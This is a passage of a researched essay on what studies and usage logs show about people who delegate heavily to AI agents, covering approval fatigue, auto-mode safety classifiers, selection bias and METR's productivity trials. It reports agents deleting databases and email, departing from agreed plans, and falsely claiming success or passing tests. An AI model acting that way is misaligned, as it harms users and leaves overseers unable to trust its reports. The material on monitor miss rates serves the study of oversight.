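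Even within the survey, part of the experience effect may come from how Mittal and colleagues measured it. Participants who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others rated an imagined one after reading a story about it. One story about an agent straying from its plan ends with the loss of an entire live database. Someone whose most recent case was a skipped test would naturally give a lower rating than someone imagining the loss of that database, even if they agreed on how bad each event was.

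The survey also left out people who had quit, because it recruited frequent delegators. Suppose 100 people experience some failure. For 80 of them it is minor, with a severity of 2, and for 20 it is a disaster, with a severity of 5, so the average is 2.6. If 15 of the 20 then give up on agents, the average among the remaining 85 is about 2.2. Their quitting creates a gap of 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the survey, even if nobody changes their mind about how severe the failure was.

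### Do they know more, or have they got used to it?

If some of the effect is real, one explanation is that experienced users have learned which failures are harmless. Their calm would then be informative, and newcomers should worry less. Another is that they have become used to risk, in which case their calm is due more to them than to how safe the agents are.

There is some evidence that they have learned something. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Most were experienced, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. Several matched their checking to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. A participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues also responded sensibly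 when an agent did more than it was asked. This person looked through the changes, discarded them, redid the work and rated the failure "slightly serious", which seems about right for someone who can restore the old version with one command.

But the developers in the interviews also took shortcuts. They rarely watched the agent work, and several treated its plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from the expected course of work, including agreed plans (11.5% of the failures on Reddit), or falsely reports what it has done (another 10.3%).

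Experience may lead people to choose weaker protection. Survey participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, whereas those who had experienced one leaned toward rewording their instructions or checking more by hand. Rewording is quick and often works, but Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait when it summarized a long session, and it then deleted her email. It could not have done so if it had lacked permission to delete.

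Other evidence fits the idea that people get used to risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't. One would expect the opposite if hearing about incidents made people careful. But a questionnaire can't rule out that the most intensive users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, or that they are right to consider those actions safe.

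In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. A person who clicks yes for the fortieth time that day may still know the risk and dislike it.

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a mistake, they rated their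 confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Experiencing a failure did not help for long either. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people and could easily be off by a lot, but it doesn't suggest that a bad experience leaves a lasting habit of checking.

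The experiment concerned short pieces of code, not emails or payments, and with 36 people it could have missed a modest benefit from experience. Even so, it weakens the case for trusting experienced users when they are unworried about failures that are hard to see. They probably do know which visible failures they can safely ignore, because they have dealt with the consequences, but there is little reason to think they have learned the same about failures they never noticed.

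### How to tell the difference

Knowledge and habit both make people intervene less, so more surveys of the same kind won't distinguish between them. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, three users see 100 agent failures, half harmful and half harmless, and say when they would stop the agent.

| User | Harmful failures stopped (of 50) | Harmless failures stopped (of 50) | Total stopped |
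|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Veteran who can tell them apart | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Veteran who is used to risk | 26 | 19 | 45 |

Both veterans stop the agent 45 times, and both would say in a survey that they worry less than they used to, but one lets 10 harmful failures through and the other 24. To tell the two veterans apart, researchers need to know which failures were harmful and have everyone judge the same ones. The survey by Mittal and colleagues could be adapted fairly easily by having all participants rate the same set of real incidents with known consequences.

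Testing people while they work would be better still. A researcher could give Ruth's agent a copy of her accounts, plant a few forged invoices and some harmless oddities among her bills, and see which ones she questions. She would have to agree to this in advance, which might make her more careful for a while, so the test would need to run until she stopped expecting it. The companies' logs of experienced users could supply many more cases, but only where somebody had established which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

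The study would also need to start when people first get an agent, and to keep contacting those who stop using it. If veterans are calmer only because the alarmed users left, the ratings of those who stay will hardly change between their first month and their twelfth. If veterans have learned to tell failures apart, they should question fewer harmless oddities over time but just as many forgeries. If they have only got used to risk, they should question fewer of both and start paying the forgeries.

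## Usage logs held by AI companies

Companies that run AI agents keep usage logs, which record sessions and the actions the agents took. If the agent used by Ruth, the translator, makes 730 payments in a year, the log lists all 730, including any she forgot or never noticed. Because logs record what agents did rather than what users remember, they provide the totals needed to calculate rates.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, sampled 13 million sessions by 3.2 million users from the June 2026 logs of Microsoft's coding agent, GitHub Copilot. A failure that occurred in one session in 100,000 would appear about 130 times in that sample, but the paper studied computing load and did not count failures. OpenAI's study of its Codex logs mostly concerns adoption. Use grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points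 to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026). In May, about a quarter of sampled individual users gave Codex a task that a classifier estimated at eight hours or more, according to Daniel Vaughan's *OpenAI shift to agentic AI* (2026).

Counting failures is harder than counting sessions because somebody has to decide which actions were wrong. If Ruth's agent pays a forged invoice without an error, the log records a successful payment.

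### How Anthropic studies sessions its staff do not read

Anthropic has published several log studies that bear more directly on safety. Its customers' sessions are private, so a language model reads them in place of the researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a study of chatbot conversations. A small model first discards conversations unrelated to the research question. A larger model rates each remaining conversation against written definitions and describes what happened in a few lines. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group without quoting anyone at length. The researchers see the counts and the summaries.

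Software can directly record how long an agent runs and whether the user switched on full auto-approve. Measures of whether an action was risky, or whether a person was really in charge, depend instead on a model's judgement of the transcript.

Protecting privacy this way makes rare events harder to study. Anthropic's system drops groups that contain too few cases or too few customers, so researchers would never see a group summary of a rare kind of harm that affected a handful of unusual users.

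### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses logs from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from the API through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

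Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, measured by the 99.9th percentile (a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds), grew from under 25 minutes in the early autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people came back from the holidays to more ordinary work. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, and infers that the models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

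Duration is only a rough guide to risk, though. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the Claude Code agent that followed folder links into a live project reportedly caused damage in under two minutes.

### Are experienced users still supervising?

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users now watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. If that is right, the doubling of auto-approve is much less worrying than it looks.

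This interpretation is reasonable, and part of it must be true. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. But there are other possible explanations for the numbers. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. More may also go wrong in their sessions, in which case the extra interruptions would reflect more problems rather than more vigilance.

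Longer turns could also produce the increase, even if experienced users supervise no more closely. Suppose all users have the same chance of interrupting in any given second, and that this adds up to 5% over a 45-second turn. If experienced users' turns last 83 seconds, the same chance per second adds up to 9%. Turn lengths broken down by experience would test this.

Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons, and many interruptions have little to do with catching a dangerous action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. They interrupted in another 17% because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help to carry on alone.

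Both figures are also averages, which is a more serious problem for studying heavy delegators. Suppose experienced users interrupt 15% of turns in the 60% of sessions where they approve actions by hand, and never interrupt in the 40% that run on auto-approve. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is 9%, the same as Anthropic's figure. The interruption rate within auto-approved sessions would show whether this is happening, and it matters more here than either published figure.

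The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. Such keen users may have trusted the agent from their first week.

The Decoder was more skeptical than Anthropic. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, it wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Public logs allow a partial check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their coding agents' logs. Claude Code users in this dataset interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. They objected far more often once the agent had stopped, after about 46% of prompts.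 That share was about the same when the agent had written virtually all the code.

This supports Anthropic's claim that people who delegate a lot are not simply passive, but most of this supervision happens after the agent has acted. That works well for code, which users can revert, but badly for a sent email.

The agent also appears to ask for help less often in the public logs than in Anthropic's data. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In the public logs, it asked in only about 3% of turns. The two studies cover different users and may count different things as a question, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

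### Expertise and practice

Long experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the subject it is working on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, so an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to check could count as an expert without being able to program.

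In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A novice's message led to about five agent actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Experts delegated more work per instruction, and their sessions also went better. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was evidence such as passing tests. Sessions rated novice met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

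This fits the experiment described earlier, in which programmers who knew the language well caught more hidden mistakes, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Together, these results suggest that heavy delegators are safer handing over work they could do themselves. Ruth, for example, is probably more likely to notice a bad translation than a bad tax return.

The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. It based its expertise rating partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A smooth session may make its user look knowledgeable, which would create a link between expertise and success even if knowledge contributed nothing. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. Testing users' knowledge before the session would avoid the problem.

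### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

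A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user should approve 97. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests they can be critical when they have something worth reading. But a plan may also contain more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

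These testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The post doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, 13.6% is so low that routine approval doesn't seem like much of a safeguard. The result is also consistent with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

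Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges in its engineering post that auto mode may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

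The August post also compares harm in real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The safety systems may flag the two kinds of session at different rates, so these percentages may not reflect how the two compare across all sessions. In the following example, the two percentages are Anthropic's and the other numbers are invented.

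| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |
| Serious harm per million sessions | 63 | 96 |

Under the assumed flagging rates, auto mode looks more than twice as safe among flagged sessions but is about 50% more dangerous overall. Under the true rates, auto mode could just as easily be safer overall. Publishing those rates would show which mode is safer.

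Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default. Later logs will include many users who stopped approving each step because Anthropic changed the default, so researchers can no longer treat skipping approvals as a sign of trust.

### Which actions can't be undone

The February study also graded about a million actions taken through the API. Of these, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

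The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. An agent that edits 99 files and then emails the result to a client takes one irreversible action in a hundred, but every task it completes includes one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly at 0.8%, a task of ten actions would have about an 8% chance of including at least one, and a task of a hundred actions about 55%. Nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, where agents make many small edits. Ruth's agent would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, because it mostly sends messages and pays bills.

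An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Most emails that Ruth's agent sends are presumably fine. Anthropic also can't see what happens once an action leaves its systems, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades in its sample were real or part of a test.

### Counting failures in public logs

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted failures directly in 20,574 public coding sessions. A model flagged places where the user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed claims that the transcript didn't support. In just over 90% of the remaining 16,118 failures, the user lost only effort or trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

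Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are inherently safe. Users had to point out 91% of the failures that the transcripts showed being fixed, so the low damage may depend on people watching the agent, which Ruth doesn't do. By design, the study also leaves out every failure that users missed or fixed without saying so.

The figure of eleven is also fragile because a small error rate can greatly change such a low count. The model's damage ratings matched the researchers' own in only 64% of the cases they checked. If the model had missed hard-to-reverse damage in one in a thousand of the other failures, there would be 16 more cases, and the total would more than double.

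*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a model to compare what agents told users with what the transcripts showed they had done, rather than relying on users' reactions. The model checked, for example, whether an agent that reported passing tests had run any. The paper found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat. A user who reads only the agent's summary could miss all of these cases.

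The public logs often omit sessions whose results the user threw away. A model gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

### Conversations that people liked

Logs can also provide evidence about the slow loss of judgement that incident reports miss. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe.

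Severe potential was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied by subject, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Findings about coding agents may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people delegate personal decisions.

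The actions were often messages to partners or relatives that the chatbot wrote in full and users sent unchanged. Some users regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An agent with access to the mailbox could send the message itself, without even the pause while the user copies it across.

Anthropic also analyzed conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when the transcript showed that users had gone against their own values by acting on the chatbot's value judgements or scripts. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them remained satisfied, so a company that judged safety by user ratings would miss this group. However, people who rate conversations are unlikely to be typical users, and they may rate mainly the conversations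 that stand out.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, since the users, the people giving feedback and the models all changed. The study treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how one person's judgement changes over a year. It found signs of actual harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which Sharma and colleagues consider a lower bound because people who regret something seldom tell the chatbot afterwards.

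The model's ratings fell within one level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the rating that matters most.

### What an outside check would need

Anthropic's studies cover only its own models, and most cover mainly software work, where a test can expose a mistake in seconds. Both of its large Claude Code studies also leave out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person in the session, so the best data on delegation omit some of the heaviest delegation. Non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, according to the expertise study.

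Anthropic also sells the product it is judging, and it earns more when people trust agents with longer tasks. It has published unwelcome results, including the disempowerment study and auto mode's 17% miss rate, so there is no particular reason to think it is hiding bad ones. But it chooses which questions to ask and which breakdowns to publish, so its simple counts, such as the share of sessions on auto-approve, deserve more weight than its interpretation of them.

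Outside researchers can already check part of this work. Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its classifiers in the autonomy and disempowerment studies, so researchers could run them on public logs and compare the results with human ratings, but they can't do this for private sessions. Even small discrepancies are hard to resolve from outside. For example, the disempowerment paper gives a rate of about 8% for relationship conversations, while the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%.

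The most valuable step would be to let independent reviewers read a random sample of sessions, with the users' consent and on secure computers. The sample should include sessions the classifier labeled harmless, because reading only the flagged ones can't show how many harmful sessions it missed. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 harmful sessions in a million, and reviewers then read 5,000 of the rest and find five more. That rate of one in a thousand would suggest that the classifier missed about 1,000 harmful sessions and that the true rate is about twice the published one.

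Reviewers would also need to know what happened afterwards, which is feasible for code. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers kept, and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written virtually all of it, compared with 0.12 where people had written it all. The agents may have been working on different kinds of code, so the comparison doesn't show that delegating caused the gap, but the scan does provide information that the sessions alone could not. For Ruth, somebody would have to match the agent's log with her bank's fraud reports and her clients' complaints, neither of which her AI company has.

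## Selection bias and the trials that lost their heaviest users

Even if independent reviewers could read every session on an AI company's servers, they would see only the people who use its agent and the tasks those people chose to hand over. Someone who closed their account in the spring after losing a week's work would be missing from the autumn logs. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people, tasks or events researchers observe differ systematically from those they want to know about.

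Selection bias can affect evidence from heavy delegators through who starts delegating, who continues after a bad experience, which tasks they hand over, and who reports what happened. The resulting errors go in different directions.

### Four selections

Early users of AI agents tend to be technical. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) compared about 888,000 public skill files, which are written instructions for how an agent should do a particular job, with descriptions of the tasks in 748 occupations. They describe the contributors as mostly technically sophisticated early adopters. Better-paid occupations matched the files more closely among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require a master's degree or more. The files show which tasks somebody has automated but not who uses the automation, since a programmer may well have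 written the files for accounting tasks.

Early adopters' experience probably understates the harm that the same permissions would do to other people. When GPT-5.6 Sol began deleting Joey Kudish's home directory, he recovered from backups, which many people don't have. But early adopters may also grant permissions that most people never would, such as full access without a sandbox, so their losses could overstate what ordinary users should expect.

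The direction of the bias is clearer when it comes from who keeps using agents. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to stop, so studies of current users understate harm. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a small interview study of people using AI assistant devices, left out anyone who had returned the device or cancelled the subscription, and acknowledges that those people may have had worse experiences. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) surveyed the people behind agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It invited only the 285 people whose agents were still active at the end of the study period, and 53 replied. That sample is reasonable for studying what keeps agents interesting, but it would be a poor guide to how often they cause trouble.

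Users also tend to hand over tasks they expect an agent to do well, so the failure rate on delegated tasks is probably lower than it would be if they delegated everything. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), use in finance and healthcare is still early and experimental, so the failure rate may rise as people delegate more work in those fields.

Task selection can also make an agent look safer than its user. Suppose a cautious user gives her agent 1,000 routine invoices, one of them forged, and keeps 100 odd-looking ones, ten of them forged. The agent pays the forged invoice, while she catches nine of her ten. Each has paid one forgery, so the agent's error rate is one in 1,000 and hers is one in 100. The agent looks ten times safer even though it missed the only forgery it was given.

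People who have lost something have more reason to post about it, so public accounts usually overstate how common harm is. Embarrassment can have the opposite effect, since a translator whose agent leaked a client's contract may prefer to keep quiet, much as hospital staff often leave mistakes unreported. Surveys can also be skewed by who replies. When METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI use, only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. When so few people reply, a small difference in response rates between groups can distort the results. If 10% of users had suffered harm, and 4% of them replied compared with 2% of everyone else, harmed users would make up about 18% of the replies.

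### How a 10% rate becomes 2.7% or 69%

Suppose 10,000 people start delegating broadly, and 10% of them suffer a serious loss. Of those harmed, 80% quit, while 20% of the others quit for unrelated reasons. Separately, 20% of the harmed post about their experience, compared with 1% of the rest.

| Group | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
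| Those still delegating | 200 | 7,200 | 2.7% |
| Those who posted | 200 | 90 | 69% |

A researcher who surveyed all 7,400 remaining users and got an answer from each would conclude that 2.7% had suffered a serious loss, while someone who read all 290 posts would conclude that 69% had. Both estimates would be badly wrong, even though nobody lied or miscounted.

The size of the error follows from a simple rule about odds, meaning the number of harmed people divided by the number of unharmed:

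observed odds = true odds × (chance of observing a harmed person ÷ chance of observing an unharmed person)

Here the true odds of harm are 1 to 9. A harmed person has a 20% chance of still delegating and an unharmed person has an 80% chance, so the odds of harm among those who remain are a quarter of the true odds, or 1 to 36. That is one person in 37, or 2.7%. A harmed person has a 20% chance of posting and an unharmed person has a 1% chance, so the odds of harm among posters are twenty times the true odds.

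The rule includes neither sample size nor the overall quitting rate, so surveying more of the remaining users wouldn't reduce the bias. Sensor Tower estimates that only 30% of Muse's US users were still using it after a week, but that loss would bias a harm rate only if harmed and unharmed users left at different rates.

The rule also shows why the true rate can't be worked out from the remaining users alone. The 2.7% in the example above would also appear if the true rate were 2.7% and harm had no effect on quitting. Opposite biases need not cancel, either. If the remaining users in the example posted at the same rates as everyone else, there would be 40 harmed posters and 72 unharmed ones. That gives a rate of 36%, still more than three times the true rate.

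### METR's first trial

METR has run two randomized trials of whether AI makes programmers faster. Many of the people who relied most on AI stayed out of the second, and METR documented the problem unusually well.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The trial recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, mostly expected to take two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for each one whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Otherwise, they could use no generative AI.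 METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder by chance, so the researchers used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

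These developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, which is much easier to notice than a leaked document. Satisfied users could therefore miss a leak.

The trial handled task selection well. Developers committed to their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't give the easy ones to AI. They later failed to finish seven tasks in the group without AI and six in the group with it. AI slowed developers who had none of these unfinished tasks by 21%, about the same as the full group. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, mostly because these had proved too hard or no longer mattered, and a manual review found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason.

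It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these 16 people. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The original trial also included hardly any heavy users, even by the standards of early 2025. Only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer appeared to be faster with AI. One person's result is very weak evidence, and a trial of heavy delegators would need many more developers with that much experience.

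### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and the same basic design. Its 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The pay was now $50 an hour.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but the bigger problem was that the trial had left out some developers and tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect and said they would redesign the study.

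More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason, but nobody knows what share of tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those assigned to be done without AI.

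Developers withheld some tasks before the random assignment, so randomization could not correct for the missing tasks. It makes tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit.

Withholding even a few tasks can greatly distort a trial's estimate. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 5% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the nine, the measured saving will be 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts her total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of about 50%.

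METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial is a reason to doubt their forecasts. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 12% time saving on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This is only a hint that the forecasts were informative, because the post gives no margins of error.

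TFD also tried a rough correction for the missing data. It assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the trial that gained most. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. But even this correction can only use gains that somebody in the trial achieved. If the withheld tasks really took two hours instead of 20, the correction could not represent savings that large.

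METR thinks the pay cut contributed to developers withholding tasks, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The hourly rate offers some support for this view. At $50 an hour, a developer would earn $1,000 for doing a 20-hour task by hand and only $100 for finishing it with AI in two hours, so anyone who cared mainly about money had a reason to submit it.

Measuring time was also a problem, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. People who run several agents at once are among the heaviest delegators, so the trial measured their task times badly even when they agreed to take part.

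### What a trial of speed can say about safety

METR's two trials measured how long tasks took and did not count deleted files, leaked data or bad payments, so neither shows whether delegating is safe. Their useful lesson is that if a trial requires people to work without their agents for half the time, those who depend on agents most will tend to refuse to take part or keep their most delegated work out of it.

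A trial of speed probably understates AI's benefit, because people withhold the tasks on which they expect to save the most time. The error in a safety trial is harder to predict. The trial would overstate the danger if the missing developers are the most skilled at supervising agents, and understate it if they are the ones who let an agent do 20 hours' worth of work and barely look at the result.

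METR's survey of technical workers also asked what permissions they gave their AI tools, how they reviewed the work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it. METR lacked the capacity to analyze those answers in its report, which focuses on productivity. The low response rate would make them poor evidence of how often harm occurs, but they could show whether people who grant broader permissions report different kinds of harm.

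### Enrolling people early and following those who quit

The most direct remedy is to enroll people before they get an agent and keep counting them whatever they do next. In the example of 10,000 starters, the 800 people who quit after a loss would remain in the study, so the researchers would find the true rate of 10%.

Enrolling people before they become heavy delegators requires a large study, because few people who try an agent go on to delegate heavily. If one in ten does, researchers would need to enroll 10,000 people to observe 1,000 heavy delegators. One in ten is the share that told Accenture they trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. Early enrollment also doesn't correct for differences between people who agree to join and people who decline.

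A company could partly avoid that problem by releasing an agent in stages. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on trials of AI assistance. One considered phased releases an underused opportunity, since companies often can't give everyone a new product at once. If a company chose at random which customers got the agent in January and which in April, the April group would show what happened without it for three months. The choice needs to be random, or at least unrelated to the risk of harm. OpenAI, for example, gave dots first to subscribers on its more expensive plans, who may differ from ChatGPT Plus subscribers in wealth, experience and the kind of work they delegate.

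Following up with people who leave is hard even in well-organized studies. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 of 149 AI users a year after an earlier five-week study. It compared the starting scores of those 114 with those of the missing 35 and found no significant differences. It could not compare the groups on problematic use, its main outcome, which it measured only at the end. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study of a workplace AI pilot at a state transportation department, made a similar comparison using scores from before the pilot and concluded that dropout was largely random.

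That conclusion is too strong, since scores from before the pilot can't show whether something that happened during it made people leave. In the example of 10,000, harmed and unharmed users could have been identical on the day they started. Comparing their starting scores would then show no difference, but the rate among the remaining users would still be 2.7% instead of 10%.

Calculating how much the missing people could change the answer is more informative. Suppose 10 of the 114 people who stayed in the first study had developed some problem. The rate among all 149 would be 7% if none of the missing 35 had it and 30% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the data from those who stayed can't narrow the range.

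Researchers can follow up with a random sample of the people who quit instead of finding all of them. In the example, 2,600 people quit, and 800 of them had suffered harm. A random sample of 260 would include about 80 harmed people, which is enough to estimate that 31% of quitters were harmed and to correct the overall estimate to about 10%. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample replies, and people who lost money through their own carelessness may be the least willing to reply. The follow-up would also miss harms that the quitters never noticed.

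### Weighting the people who remain

Statisticians often correct for missing participants by giving more weight to the remaining participants who resemble them. If half of the young users in a study leave and all the older ones stay, each remaining young user counts twice. Paskov and colleagues list this among the techniques that can partly repair a trial afterward but can't replace good design.

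Weighting by age or occupation works when people within each group leave for reasons unrelated to harm, but it can't correct for people leaving because they were harmed. In the example, the correct weights would count each remaining harmed user five times, since only one in five stayed, and each remaining unharmed user 1.25 times. This would restore the original 1,000 harmed and 9,000 unharmed users. But researchers could calculate those weights only if they already knew how often harmed people quit, which they would have to learn by following up with those who left.

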